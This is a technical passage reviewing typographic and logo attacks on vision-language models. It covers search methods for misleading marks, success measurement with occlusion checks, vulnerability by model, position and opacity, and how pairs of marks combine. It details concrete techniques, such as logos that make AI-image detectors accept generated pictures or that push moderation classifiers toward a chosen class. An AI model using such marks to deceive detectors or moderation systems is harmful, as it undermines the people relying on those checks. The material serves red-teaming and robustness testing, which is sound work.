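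In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues measured how well people can interpret such finds. They trained a network to respond to 12 planted triggers, such as a fork or a smiley, and asked people to identify each trigger from the output of one of nine tools. SNAFUE was among the best, but no single tool enabled people to pick the right trigger from eight options more than half the time. Showing them the output of all nine tools together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

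#### Doing without gradients

A tester who can only query the model through an online service has no access to its gradients or internal features, and so cannot use SNAFUE. Newer methods need less access. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) builds synthetic patches for LVLMs using only the text of their answers. *UNBOX* (2026) uses the classifier's output for a chosen class. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the drawing. The language model then revises the description to raise the score. The loop produces a ranked list of descriptions that strongly activate the class.

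Neither method produces existing logos or words. A tester could search a logo collection for logos that match UNBOX's descriptions and paste them onto images, but would still have to measure their effect, because something that activates a class when it fills the whole picture may have no effect as a small mark in a corner.

### Choosing words by their similarity to the image

For text, there is a rule that takes much less work. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, wrote each of the 579 single-word ImageNet class names on 30,940 images that OpenCLIP had classified correctly, producing almost 18 million attacked images. Some words misled the model far more often than others.

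The team then sorted the words into three groups by how often the model chose the class written on the image: under 5%, 5 to 20%, and over 20%. In every group, attacks succeeded more often when the word was more similar to the image, measured by the cosine between CLIP's text vector for the word and its image vector for the clean picture.

This is expected because CLIP scores classes using the same cosine, apart from the wording of the prompt. The most similar wrong class name is therefore roughly the runner-up on the clean image, and it has the smallest lead to overcome. The rule also finds confusions that a person would miss. For a pizza it chose "sidewinder", a snake, and the attack worked, as did the more intuitive choice of "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, for a dragonfly.

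When each word could be used on only one image, choosing words by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over choosing at random. When a word could appear on up to ten images, choosing by similarity still did better than favouring the words with the highest average success. This suggests that the best word depends on the image, so a single ranking for all images gives a lower success rate than choosing words for each image.

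For 579 images and 579 words, the rule needs 1,158 encodings, whereas pasting every word onto every image would take 335,241 queries. But the rule needs the model's vectors, or those of a similar public model. Wang and colleagues, for example, used CLIP's similarities to attack InstructBLIP, an LVLM.

The evidence for non-matching marks is indirect, because every word in the study was a class name. The rule also selects whichever wrong class is closest, so a tester can't use it to find out whether "senior" can become "child". A tester could adapt it by encoding each candidate mark on its own and comparing the result with the text vector of the target class. This would take 87,000 encodings for the whole logo bank, a tenth of the queries in a two-class ranking. It would probably favour obvious marks such as the Airbus logo, and it may miss the Wi-Fi icon.

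*QuISE* (2026) gives some support for searching by content before fonts and styles. It tested two LVLMs on 600 attacked image-question pairs, changing either the look of the pasted text (by blurring it, rotating it or using a new font) or the words themselves (by replacing, scrambling or deleting them). The content mattered more than the look. But replacing a word changes both its letters and its meaning, so the experiment cannot show which of the two should guide a search. CLIP responds to misspellings such as "senors", so a tester should try both with it.

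### Asking a model for suggestions

An LVLM can also propose the attack. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) tried a class-based attack, in which they asked LLaVA 1.5 which other class was most similar to the correct one and pasted that name onto the image. They also tried a descriptive attack, in which they asked GPT-4V to recommend a text that would mislead it, and it replied with a wrong class and a sentence to make that class believable. For an old Volkswagen, it proposed "Audi" and explained the car's dated look as a modern take on an old design.

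The team tested four LVLMs from 2023 on photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. They put the text in a white margin, so that it could not cover the object, and offered the correct class alongside the wrong ones that the various attacks had proposed. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Text in the margin | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Random wrong class | 36.4% |
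| Similar class, named by LLaVA | 27.9% |
| Similar class, found with CLIP's vectors | 25.9% |
| Wrong class and description, written by GPT-4V | 19.7% |

Asking LLaVA for a similar class worked well, but looking one up with LLaVA's own CLIP encoder worked slightly better on average. LLaVA's suggestions were stronger against LLaVA itself, lowering its accuracy to 13.2%, compared with 18.3% for CLIP's. CLIP's were much stronger against GPT-4V, lowering its accuracy to 38.9%, compared with 50.9% for LLaVA's. A tester who can compute similarities has little reason to ask a language model for a class name, but a language model can also write the description, which similarity scores can't provide. The open models of the time did not respond usefully when asked for a description, so the team used GPT-4V.

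*Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes SceneTAP, a later method in which a language model plans both the misleading text and where to place it so that it looks natural in the scene.

All these texts name or describe a wrong class, so we can learn little from them about non-matching marks. A tester could instead ask a model for related words, misspellings and logos, but the replies would probably be plausible, such as a pension fund's logo for "senior", and seem unlikely to include Motorola for "harmless".

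#### A well-informed guess

Sometimes a person can guess a good mark without any search. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) asked recent models whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They pasted the logo of Getty Images, a photo agency, on AI-generated pictures and the logo of Google's Gemini on real ones. On one of their two datasets, the Getty logo made GPT-5.4 accept as real 58.9% of the AI-generated pictures it had previously caught, compared with 4.3% for a pair of random words. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 38.0% and 6.1%.

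The Gemini logo shows the risk of relying on a guess. It changed the answer to "fake" on 52.2% of real photographs for Qwen3.8 without its reasoning mode, but on only 2.8% for GLM-4.6V-Flash, where the random words changed 8.8%. GLM may be resistant to logos, or another logo may work on it. Lee and colleagues did not rank any alternatives, so their low rates don't show which explanation is right.

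### Reading associations from a model's rankings

A model's own rankings can supply hints that do not depend on anyone's intuition. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, start with a set of pictures, such as faces, and a query, such as "person". One model captions every picture, and another extracts the things that the captions mention. The VLM under test then ranks the pictures by how well they match the query. For each thing $e$, the method compares its frequency among the $k$ top-ranked pictures with its frequency in the whole set:

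$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

A clearly positive value means that the VLM tends to rank pictures with that feature higher. For the query "person", the share of smiling faces was 12.3 percentage points higher among the top-ranked pictures than in the full set for a VLM called AIMv2. Of the 15 such associations that the team could check on a second collection of faces, 14 had the same direction there.

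SPELUNKA needs the VLM's scores but doesn't paste anything onto the pictures, so it finds correlations rather than attacks. For example, smiling faces might rank higher because they are better lit. The team proved that a captioner with errors still gives the right sign for the correlation on average, as long as it detects the feature better than chance. The proof assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rate in the top-ranked pictures as in the rest, which may not hold if it learned the same associations from the web as the VLM.

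Parent and colleagues did not test logos, and their method finds only features that appear in the pictures and that the captioner mentions. A tester could use it on web images full of signs and brands to find themes, such as medical symbols for "senior", and then paste in examples to see whether they change the classifier's answer.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Work for one target | Likely to miss |
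|---|---|---|---|
| SLANT | Predicted labels | 87,000 queries per test image | Logos that fail in the top left corner |
| SNAFUE | Gradients and internal features | About 76,000 pasted images, most with gradients | Marks unlike its synthetic patches |
| Word-image similarity | Image and text vectors | One encoding per image and per word | Words that work without being similar to the image |
| Self-generated attacks | Text answers | About one question per image | Associations that a model would not put into words |

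Exhaustive ranking suits a tester who has a copy of the model and a short list of classes. It is slow, but it measures the actual effect of every mark in the collection, however strange. It is also the best choice when missing a weakness would be harmful, as in content moderation. SNAFUE is worth the extra effort when the tester has the weights and wants to look beyond logos and text to everyday objects.

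If any wrong answer counts as a failure, embedding similarity suits long lists of classes or a service that charges for queries. For an LVLM that returns only text, asking a model to suggest misleading text is a sensible way to start, especially if an attacker could add whole sentences. A suggestion that works reveals a real weakness after a handful of queries, but if none works, the LVLM may still be vulnerable to other marks.

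These methods also work well together. A tester can collect candidates from similarity scores and suggestions, add 5,000 random marks from the 87,000, and rank them all by pasting. Testing the random marks takes 50,000 queries in a two-class task with ten images per class, and lets the tester check whether the shortcuts are missing much. If the shortcuts had missed 50 strong marks, the random sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If a strong mark turns up only in the random sample, that is a good reason to run the full ranking.

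## Measuring success, and what the tests found

A pasted mark can change a classifier's answer by adding evidence for the wrong class or by hiding evidence for the right one, which researchers call occlusion. For example, a sticker over someone's mouth may stop a classifier from recognising a smile, whatever the sticker shows. Only added evidence reveals a spurious correlation, so a fair test has to separate the two effects.

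In their 2024 study of self-generated attacks, Qraitem and colleagues avoided occlusion by writing in a white margin, but someone who sticks a label on a real object has no such margin. For the web artifacts, the team pasted marks onto the picture and added a check for occlusion.

### The masking check

The check uses a second copy of each test image. One copy has the artifact pasted at some position, and the other has the same area blanked out. If the model misclassifies the blanked copy, the area contained something it needed, and Qraitem and colleagues discard the image. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the remaining images that the model assigns to the target class once the artifact is in place. In the notation used above, with $x_i^{\neg l}$ for image $i$ with area $l$ blanked out, $y_i$ for its correct class and $N$ for the number of images that pass the check:

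$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i \oplus a) = c^* \;\text{ and }\; F(x_i^{\neg l}) = y_i\big]$$

The second condition in the brackets is always true because $N$ counts only images that pass. It is included to remind the reader which images are eligible.

Suppose a tester pastes a mark onto four photographs of older people to make a model answer "child":

| Photograph | Answer with the area blanked out | Answer with the mark | Result |
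|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | senior | child | Success |
| 2 | senior | child | Success |
| 3 | senior | adult | Failure |
| 4 | adult | child | Excluded |

The ASR is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The third photograph counts as a failure because the model's wrong answer, "adult", was not the target. The fourth doesn't count for or against the attack, because the mark may have covered the person's grey hair. The model's accuracy on the marked photographs is zero, which could be mistaken for a perfect attack. Without the check, the success rate would be 75%. Applying the check but still dividing by all four photographs would give 50%.

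The check is probably a little too strict. A blank rectangle hides everything behind it, while the letters of a word leave gaps, so the check can exclude images in which the word itself hid nothing important. The model likely only just classified those images correctly, and such images are the easiest to flip, so excluding them should lower the ASR.

It also makes it harder to compare positions fairly. A mark in the middle of a face covers the eyes and nose, so the test includes only faces that the model can classify without them. A mark in a corner is tested on a much more ordinary set of images.

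#### Controls for the presence of a mark

Even a mark that hides nothing might confuse a classifier simply by being there. The random logos in SLANT, which had little effect, are one control for this. Lee and colleagues used another in their 2026 tests of AI-image detectors, comparing "Answer: REAL" with random word pairs of the same length, such as "piano basket", which cover about the same area. On one of their datasets, the instruction made the specialised detector Ivy-xDetector accept as real 77.5% of the AI-generated images it had previously caught, while the random words did so for 21.5%. The wording clearly matters, but unrelated text can also change the detector's answer.

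Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) provide the closest control in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, then made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the colour of the note. The two versions hide the same things and differ only in the writing. When 99 VLMs chose between the name of the object and the word on the note, the writing lowered average accuracy by 26 percentage points. These are classic typographic attacks, since the word on the note is one of the two possible answers, but they show that occlusion is not needed for a large effect.

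### The five tasks

Qraitem and colleagues tested their artifacts on three tasks about people and two about other things:

| Task | Dataset | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | FairFace | 2 |
| Age | FairFace | 4, from child to senior |
| Smiling or not | CelebA | 2 |
| Aircraft | FGVC Aircraft | Models or manufacturers |
| Country | Country211 | 211 |

The paper describes its tests inconsistently in places. It refers to five datasets, but two of the five tasks use the same one, FairFace. It says the aircraft task is to predict models, of which FGVC Aircraft has 100, but the targets in its examples are Boeing and Airbus, which are manufacturers. Another example target is "brown hair", but none of the five tasks concerns hair. The aircraft discrepancy matters most for interpreting the results, because a mark's target class has far fewer alternatives in a list of manufacturers than in a list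 of models.

Every artifact was opaque and a "10th of the image size", which could mean a tenth of the width or a tenth of the area. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for CLIP, a square artifact would be about 22 pixels wide if the fraction refers to width and about 71 if it refers to area, a tenfold difference in area. Anyone repeating the tests would need to check the released code before comparing results.

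### Which marks work best

Single artifacts reached success rates of up to 90%. Text was the most effective kind, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. This order fits what Lin and colleagues found about parrot captions. A defender who checks images only for text will miss graphics without text, which are the weakest kind but still work fairly often.

More surprisingly, Qraitem and colleagues reported in their conference slides that the text they found on the web worked better than classic typographic attacks, which use the class name itself, such as "senior". An attacker has only one class name to try but thousands of scraps of text. Some of those are near-copies of the name, such as "senors", and the search keeps the variant the model responds to most strongly. The result therefore shows that the best of many variants can beat the correct spelling, but not that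 a typical misspelling does.

The artifacts also raised the model's average confidence in the target class, and text raised it most. This is partly due to the softmax, because the model picks the target class only when that class has the highest probability. The increase therefore adds little evidence of a weakness beyond the success rates, but it is a reason for operators not to rely on a confidence threshold to catch these errors.

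### Which models are most vulnerable

#### CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA

OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the three designs to every kind of artifact. SigLIP and LLaVA were about equally vulnerable, and moderately less so than CLIP. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that SigLIP benefits from scoring each image-caption pair separately, and that LLaVA benefits from its later training on smaller, curated datasets with fewer logos. They did not test either explanation, and the models also differ in other ways. SigLIP, for instance, was trained on a different collection of web images.

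Results from Westerhoff and colleagues give the first explanation some support. Among models trained on the same set of captions, those with the SigLIP design classified 75.8% of the sticky-note photographs correctly, compared with 69.0% for those with the CLIP design. Differences in captions therefore cannot explain the gap, though the models may have differed in other ways besides design.

For LLaVA, the language model seems to matter a good deal. All the LLaVA versions that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the same OpenAI image encoder. On its own, that encoder chose the correct object in only 33.9% of the photographs, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually chose the written word instead. LLaVA 1.6 scored 58.4% with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The encoder was equally vulnerable in both, so the improvement arose after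 the image had been encoded. The version with 13 billion parameters did no better than the smallest, so accuracy does not rise steadily with size.

#### Encoder size

Qraitem and colleagues compared three CLIP encoders, ViT-B-32, ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14, and found that larger encoders were more vulnerable to text, which they attribute to a better ability to read. However, the encoders also differ in the size of the square patches into which they cut the image. In each name, "B" or "L" stands for a "base" or "large" network, and the number is the patch width in pixels. The largest encoder also has the smallest patches, which should preserve more of the detail in small letters.

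Westerhoff and colleagues tested a wider range. The table shows encoders trained on LAION-2B, from the smallest network to the largest:

| Encoder | Patch width in pixels | Accuracy on the sticky-note photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 32 | 74.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 16 | 69.2% |
| ViT-L-14 | 14 | 62.5% |
| ViT-H-14 | 14 | 63.0% |
| ViT-g-14 | 14 | 61.9% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 14 | 70.9% |

The first two networks are about the same size, and halving the patch width lowered the score by 5.5 points. Among the four encoders with 14-pixel patches, the largest was the most accurate. Across all 99 VLMs, the team found no noticeable correlation between size and vulnerability. The trend that Qraitem and colleagues saw holds for their three encoders, but patch size may explain it just as well as network size does, and a tester should not assume that a small model is safe.

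#### Training data

A model trained on DataComp, a collection filtered for quality, was only slightly more robust to artifacts than one trained on LAION. Qraitem and colleagues conclude that curating the training data has little effect, probably because DataComp's filter was not designed to remove logos or stray text.

The paper is unclear about which LAION collection they used, naming LAION-2B in its list of models but "uncurated Laion400M" in its results. The inconsistency may not matter much, since Westerhoff and colleagues measured almost identical accuracy for ViT-B-16 encoders trained on the two (69.2% and 69.0%). The word "uncurated" is more misleading, because the creators of both collections used CLIP to select image-caption pairs. The comparison is therefore between two filtered collections and provides little evidence about the effects of filtering in general.

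Westerhoff and colleagues' results suggest that the type of filter matters a lot. They compared ViT-B-16 encoders trained on different selections from CommonPool, the pool of web data behind DataComp:

| Selection from the pool | Accuracy on the sticky-note photographs |
|---|---|
| Captions related to ImageNet classes | 91.8% |
| Images related to ImageNet classes | 91.0% |
| No filter | 88.7% |
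| DataComp's filter | 80.1% |
| LAION's filter | 79.2% |
| High similarity according to OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2% |

A model trained on pairs selected with CLIP scored 17.5 points lower than one trained on unfiltered pairs. Filtering with CLIP seems to pass CLIP's weakness on to the new model.

A high score here does not necessarily mean a better model, because an encoder that can barely recognise text will also ignore the note. Of the four LVLMs that Qraitem and colleagues tested in 2024, MiniGPT-4 was the least accurate on clean images but also lost the smallest share of its accuracy to misleading text. They attributed this to its poor text recognition. Every attack in the table used the name of a possible answer, so the effect of filtering on logo attacks remains untested.

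### Tasks about people

Artifacts were more successful on faces than on aircraft or countries, and the difference was largest for text. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that web text often appears with concepts about people, while recognising an aircraft depends on fine visual details. They conclude that the attacks pose a greater risk to systems that classify people.

The number of classes is a simpler explanation. In the gender and smiling tasks, any mistake is a success for the attacker, because there is only one wrong answer. On Country211, a mark meant to make the model answer "Japan" fails if the answer becomes "South Korea" or any of 208 other wrong countries. The masking check may widen the gap. Guessing a country from a photograph is hard, so the images that pass probably contain obvious clues, such as a famous building, which make it harder for a small logo to change the model's answer.

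A tester could separate the two explanations by offering the model only two countries at a time. If artifacts then worked as well on countries as on faces, the length of the list would explain the difference. The practical warning applies either way, since real systems that sort faces often have only a few classes.

### Position, size and opacity

Text worked best at the top centre of the image, with a success rate of up to 70%. Graphics with text also worked best there, but position made less difference. Graphics without text had a lower success rate, which was about the same in every position. Qraitem and colleagues point out that headlines and watermarks often appear near the top of web images. The masking check may also affect the results, because it leaves different images in the test for different positions.

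The most effective position for misleading marks varies between models. Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of marks in six positions on two specialised detectors of AI-generated images. Averaged over both detectors, the top centre was the weakest position, at 34.3%, and the bottom centre the strongest, at 37.9%. However, one detector was more vulnerable to marks at the bottom, while the other was generally more vulnerable to marks at the top. An attacker who can query the model would therefore benefit from testing different positions on it, and a defender gains little by inspecting only the top of an image.

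Making the marks smaller or fainter reduced their success in every test. In the tests by Qraitem and colleagues, graphics without text lost the most and text the least. Lee and colleagues give figures for opacity and lettering:

| Change to the mark | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Opacity 5% | 12.5% |
| Opacity 20% | 24.4% |
| Opacity 40% | 30.4% |
| Opacity 95% (standard) | 34.3% |
| Font size 2% of the image's shorter side | 22.7% |
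| Font size 6% (standard) | 34.3% |

At 20% opacity, a mark kept about 70% of its effect. Someone glancing at the picture could easily overlook writing that faint, so people checking uploaded images may catch far fewer attacks that use faint marks than attacks that use bold ones.

All these marks were digital, and physical ones may be somewhat weaker. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the handwriting on their sticky notes with the same words in a computer font, the VLMs' average loss of accuracy rose from 26 to 36 percentage points. The digital notes still predicted the effect of the real ones quite well, since on average about 95% of the handwritten attacks that fooled a VLM also worked in digital form. Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones.

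### A test on image captions

Classification is not the only use of a VLM. In retrieval, the model receives a picture and picks the best-matching caption from a large collection. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, in *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, tried their attacks on Flickr30K, a dataset of photographs with captions, and looked at the caption that the model ranked first:

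| Kind of artifact | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Graphics with text | 83.4% |
| Graphics without text | 63.8% |
| Text | 63.4% |

Text is no longer the most effective of the three kinds. It falls 20 points behind graphics with text and is level with graphics without words. This may be because captions are whole sentences. A misspelling such as "senors" is effective when one of the possible answers is "senior", but a collection of scene descriptions may contain no caption that closely resembles it. A logo may add more of a scene or theme for the model to match. If so, the ranking of the three kinds depends on the form of the answers, and a tester whose system searches for images or captions should not focus mainly on text.

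The retrieval result is harder to interpret than the others because the supplement does not define success. The task has no classes, so success could mean that the model ranked a particular caption first, or that it ranked any wrong caption first. The second is much easier to achieve, and it would include any pictures that the model already matched with the wrong caption before the attack.

### Weaknesses of the success rate

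Like the search score, the ASR does not subtract how often the model already chose the target class. The masking check removes most of this error, because a model that classifies the blanked copy correctly has not chosen the target class for it. But if an image passes the check only narrowly, the model's answer may change to the target class whatever the attacker pastes.

Some models also have a default answer when an image is disturbed. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the random words that made Ivy-xDetector accept 21.5% of AI-generated images as real had the opposite effect on only 0.2% of real photographs. Any mark would look fairly effective in the first direction and useless in the second. A fairer score subtracts the result for random marks $r$ of the same size, in the same place:

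$$\text{excess}(a) = \text{ASR}(a) - \text{average ASR}(r)$$

The Getty Images logo made the same detector accept 69.7% of the AI-generated images, an excess of about 48 points. The attack is still strong, but two random words would have produced almost a third of its raw success.

Averages can also hide a highly vulnerable class among safe ones. Qraitem and colleagues report several of their results as averages over all models and tasks. With Ivy-xDetector, the Getty logo succeeded on 69.7% of images, while the Gemini logo, pasted on real photographs, succeeded on 0.3%. The average, 35%, is far from both. In content moderation, an attacker needs only one class that is easy to imitate, such as "harmless", so a tester should report each target class separately and highlight the worst one.

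The ASR also doesn't reflect how many images were eligible. If a model passes the masking check on 40% of photographs and a mark flips half of those, the ASR is 50%, but the mark has caused a proven error on only 20% of all the photographs. For a second model with the same ASR but 90% of photographs eligible, that figure would be 45%, yet the ASR alone makes the two models look equally vulnerable.

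The reported rates are for the top-ranked artifacts, each in its most effective position. They are suitable for estimating what a determined attacker can do, although sampling errors in the search may have hidden an even more effective mark. They are not suitable for estimating how often the logos and signs that happen to appear in ordinary photographs cause mistakes, because most logos have very little effect. To estimate that risk, a tester would have to draw marks at random from the kind of images the system will receive and leave them where they usually appear.

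## Combining artifacts

An attacker can also paste several marks onto the same image. Qraitem and colleagues tested this in three studies, and the extra marks or text usually made the attack stronger. In the study of web artifacts, they attribute the increase to reinforcement, meaning that a model relies more on a word and on a logo when each appears with the other.

How a tester should search depends on whether the effects of marks add up or reinforce each other. If they add up, the best pairs consist of marks that are strong on their own, which a ranking of single marks has already found. If they reinforce each other, two marks that look harmless alone could be effective together, and that ranking would miss them.

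### Pairs of different kinds

Qraitem and colleagues measured the success rates of text, graphics with text and graphics without text, alone and in pairs. They averaged the results over all models and tasks. Text was effective alone, and adding a graphic raised its success rate, to nearly 100% in some cases. Graphics without text were only moderately effective alone, but adding text raised their success rate substantially.

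It is harder to tell which pairs were strongest, because the team labels the three kinds of artifact A, B and C and uses the letters inconsistently. They describe the two best pairs, A+B and A+C, as text with either kind of graphic, which would make A text. But they describe B+C as graphics without text combined with text, which would make A graphics with text. In the supplement, they list the kinds in the order graphics with text, graphics without text, and text. If the letters follow that order, A+B is a pair of graphics. On either reading, text combined with graphics that contain text is one of the two best pairs, which is unsurprising because these two kinds were also the most effective alone.

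The top success rate is 100% in the abstract but "near 100%" in the body. This difference matters little, because even 100 successes on 100 test images would be compatible with a true rate of about 96%, by the Wilson interval. The ambiguity of "some cases" matters more, because the phrase could mean certain pairs of artifact types or certain models and tasks.

The comparison between single marks and pairs may also be uneven. Qraitem and colleagues define their masking check for one mark and do not explain how they applied it to two. If they blanked out only one of the two areas, the other mark could have hidden something important, and the resulting error would count as a successful attack. If they blanked out both, the test of pairs included only images that the model could classify with two areas missing. Pairs could also be at a disadvantage because the top centre was the best place for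 both text and graphics with text, and two marks can't both go there.

### Up to four logos

In SLANT, Qraitem and colleagues pasted up to four logos in the corners of each image, starting at the top left and continuing clockwise. For ImageNet, they used logos that pushed CLIP towards one of four classes: traffic light, iPod, starfish or parachute. CLIP's overall accuracy fell as they added logos. Its precision for the target class (the share of images labelled "traffic light", for example, that really show one) fell further, almost to zero in some cases.

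A precision near zero makes the logos' effect look larger than it is, because each class is a small share of the dataset. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images of traffic lights and 49,950 other images. If a model recognised all 50 traffic lights but gave the same label to 1% of the other images, it would produce about 500 false positives, and its precision would be 50 out of 550, or 9%. The fall in overall accuracy is a better guide to how many images the logos affected.

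The team also asked models to choose between opposite adjectives for faces, such as "innocent" and "criminal". With more logos, the rate of negative adjectives approached 100% for both versions of CLIP that they tested. But in one test, a single logo raised the rate for "cruel" by almost 60%, to nearly 100%, and the rate for "greedy" by 40%. When one logo brings a rate close to 100%, the other three can barely raise it, so the result provides little evidence about how logos combine. CLIP-based content moderation systems also became less accurate as the team added logos.

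These results show that an attack can become stronger without mixing plain text and graphics, since every mark was a logo from the same search. The higher success rates for text with a graphic may therefore come from using two effective marks of any kind.

SLANT cannot show how much each extra logo contributes in general, because the team selected the logos for their effect in the top left corner. The logos in the other three corners may have been weaker because of their position.

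### A class name with a sentence

The self-generated attacks of 2024 combined two pieces of text: the name of a wrong class and a sentence that made it believable. To find out what the sentence contributed, Qraitem and colleagues compared three versions of the attack:

| Text in the margin | GPT-4V | LLaVA, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | Baseline | Baseline |
| Class name and a sentence written for another image | About the same as the baseline | Stronger than the baseline |
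| Class name and the sentence written for this image | Strongest | Strongest |

For the three open models, even a sentence about something else made the attack stronger. It may have distracted the models by adding text, or misled them by supporting another wrong class. The team measured accuracy, which falls with any wrong answer, so the test cannot show whether the sentence made the pasted class name more convincing.

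GPT-4V's results are better evidence that a model can process two pieces of text jointly. An unrelated sentence made almost no difference, so the amount of text does not explain the results. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V's stronger reasoning let it detect when the sentence did not match the picture.

The experiment lacks a fourth version with the fitting sentence but no class name. A sentence about a carmaker reviving an old design might point to the wrong car by itself. Without that version, we can't tell whether the sentence strengthened the effect of the class name or provided separate evidence for the same answer. The result comes from a 2023 model that could reason about sentences, and may not extend to a CLIP classifier choosing between "senior" and "child".

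### Why a higher success rate does not prove reinforcement

Suppose one mark succeeds on 60% of images and another on 30%. If the two succeed independently of each other, the share of images on which at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.3) = 0.72.$$

An attacker who pastes both marks could therefore expect a success rate of 72%, provided that neither mark interferes with the other. The second mark works on some of the images where the first fails, so the model doesn't have to combine the marks to produce this rate.

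Even 72% is not an upper limit. If the marks work on different images, at least one of them succeeds on 90%. If the weaker mark works only on images that the stronger one already flips, the figure is 60%. The table gives the same calculation for stronger marks:

| Success rates of the marks alone | As much overlap as possible | Independent | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 60% | 72% | 90% |
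| 80% and 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% and 70% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

The best single artifacts succeeded on about 90% of images. If two such artifacts worked independently, at least one would succeed on 99% of images, so a rate near 100% for a pair needs no special explanation.

#### Marks that add up

Two marks can also succeed together on an image where each fails alone, and this still does not require reinforcement. Suppose that the correct class leads the target by 3 points, and that one mark reduces the lead by 2 points and the other by 1.5:

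| Marks on the image | Lead of the correct class | Probability of the target class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5% | Correct |
| Word | 1 | 27% | Correct |
| Logo | 1.5 | 18% | Correct |
| Word and logo | −0.5 | 62% | Target |

Each mark has the same effect on the score whether or not the other is present. The answer changes because their combined effect of 3.5 points is larger than the original answer's lead. The probabilities are misleading here too, because the word alone raises the target's probability by about 22 percentage points and the logo alone by about 13, but together they raise it by 57. The increase beyond the sum of the two comes from the softmax, which turns equal changes in score into unequal changes in probability.

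When the effects of two marks add up, their combined success rate can also exceed the prediction of the formula for independent marks, which gave the 72% benchmark. Suppose the leads on a set of images are spread evenly between 0 and 5 points. The word cuts the lead by 2 points and succeeds on 40% of images, and the logo cuts it by 1.5 points and succeeds on 30%. Together they cut it by 3.5 points and succeed on 70%, while the formula predicts only 58%. If the leads ranged from 0 to 3 points instead, the word would succeed on 67% of images, the logo on 50%, and the two together on all of them.

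A success rate of 100%, or one well above the independent prediction, could therefore occur even if marks never affect each other. The results of Qraitem and colleagues show that pairs are more dangerous than single marks, but not why.

### Measuring the interaction directly

To test for reinforcement, a tester should compare scores rather than answers. Write $d$ for the target's score minus the correct class's score, $d(\varnothing)$ for its value without either mark, $d(a)$ and $d(b)$ for its values with one mark, and $d(a,b)$ for its value with both. The interaction is

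$$I = d(a,b) - d(a) - d(b) + d(\varnothing).$$

In the example above, $I = 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 - 3 = 0$, so the effects of the two marks add up. If the target had led by 1.5 points with both marks, the interaction would be 1, which would be evidence that the marks reinforce each other. If the correct class had kept a lead of 0.5 points, the interaction would be −1, and the marks would be partly redundant or would interfere with each other.

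Researchers already use this kind of calculation to explain what VLMs respond to. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes the same difference for pairs of an image patch and a piece of text. It repeats the calculation with different parts of the remaining input visible and takes a weighted average. A positive result means the patch and the text contribute more together than separately, and a negative one indicates conflict or redundancy.

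FIxLIP, a method from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), can also measure interactions between two parts of the same image. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) builds on it to explain a medical version of CLIP. FIxLIP hides various parts of the image and text, records the similarity score each time, and fits an approximation of the form

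$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}},$$

where $M$ is the set of visible parts, $e_0$ is a baseline, $e_i$ is the effect of one part, and $e_{\{i,j\}}$ is the interaction between two. With only two marks to show or hide, the formula has four unknowns and there are four scores, so the interaction term works out to be exactly $I$. These methods explain a model's response to ordinary inputs, but a tester could treat each pasted mark as one part and use the same arithmetic.

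#### Controls for area and kind

Two marks cover twice the area of one, and Qraitem and colleagues found that smaller marks were less effective. Some of a pair's advantage could therefore come from its larger area. A simple control is to compare the pair with a single mark of the same total area, about 1.4 times as wide and as high as each mark in the pair.

A better control fills both positions in every version of the image. The tester uses a random word and a random logo as placeholders and swaps in the misleading marks one at a time:

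| Position 1 | Position 2 | Score it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Random logo | $d(\varnothing)$ |
| Misleading word | Random logo | $d(a)$ |
| Random word | Misleading logo | $d(b)$ |
| Misleading word | Misleading logo | $d(a,b)$ |

If the random marks are the same size as the misleading ones, the marks cover the same area and hide the same parts of the image in all four versions. Each mark also stays in one position, so differences in placement can't affect the result. The tester should repeat this with several random marks and many images, because one random mark might happen to favour the target.

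The tester also needs pairs of the same kind, such as two words or two logos, because an interaction between a word and a logo might reflect something that happens with any two marks. For example, CLIP rescales every image vector to length 1, so the effects of two marks on the final scores might not add up exactly even if their changes to the original vector do. If a word and a logo show a clearly larger interaction than two words or two logos of similar strength, this would support the claim that text and graphics reinforce each other. If all the pairs give about the same result, mixing text and graphics is not important.

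### Shortcuts learned together

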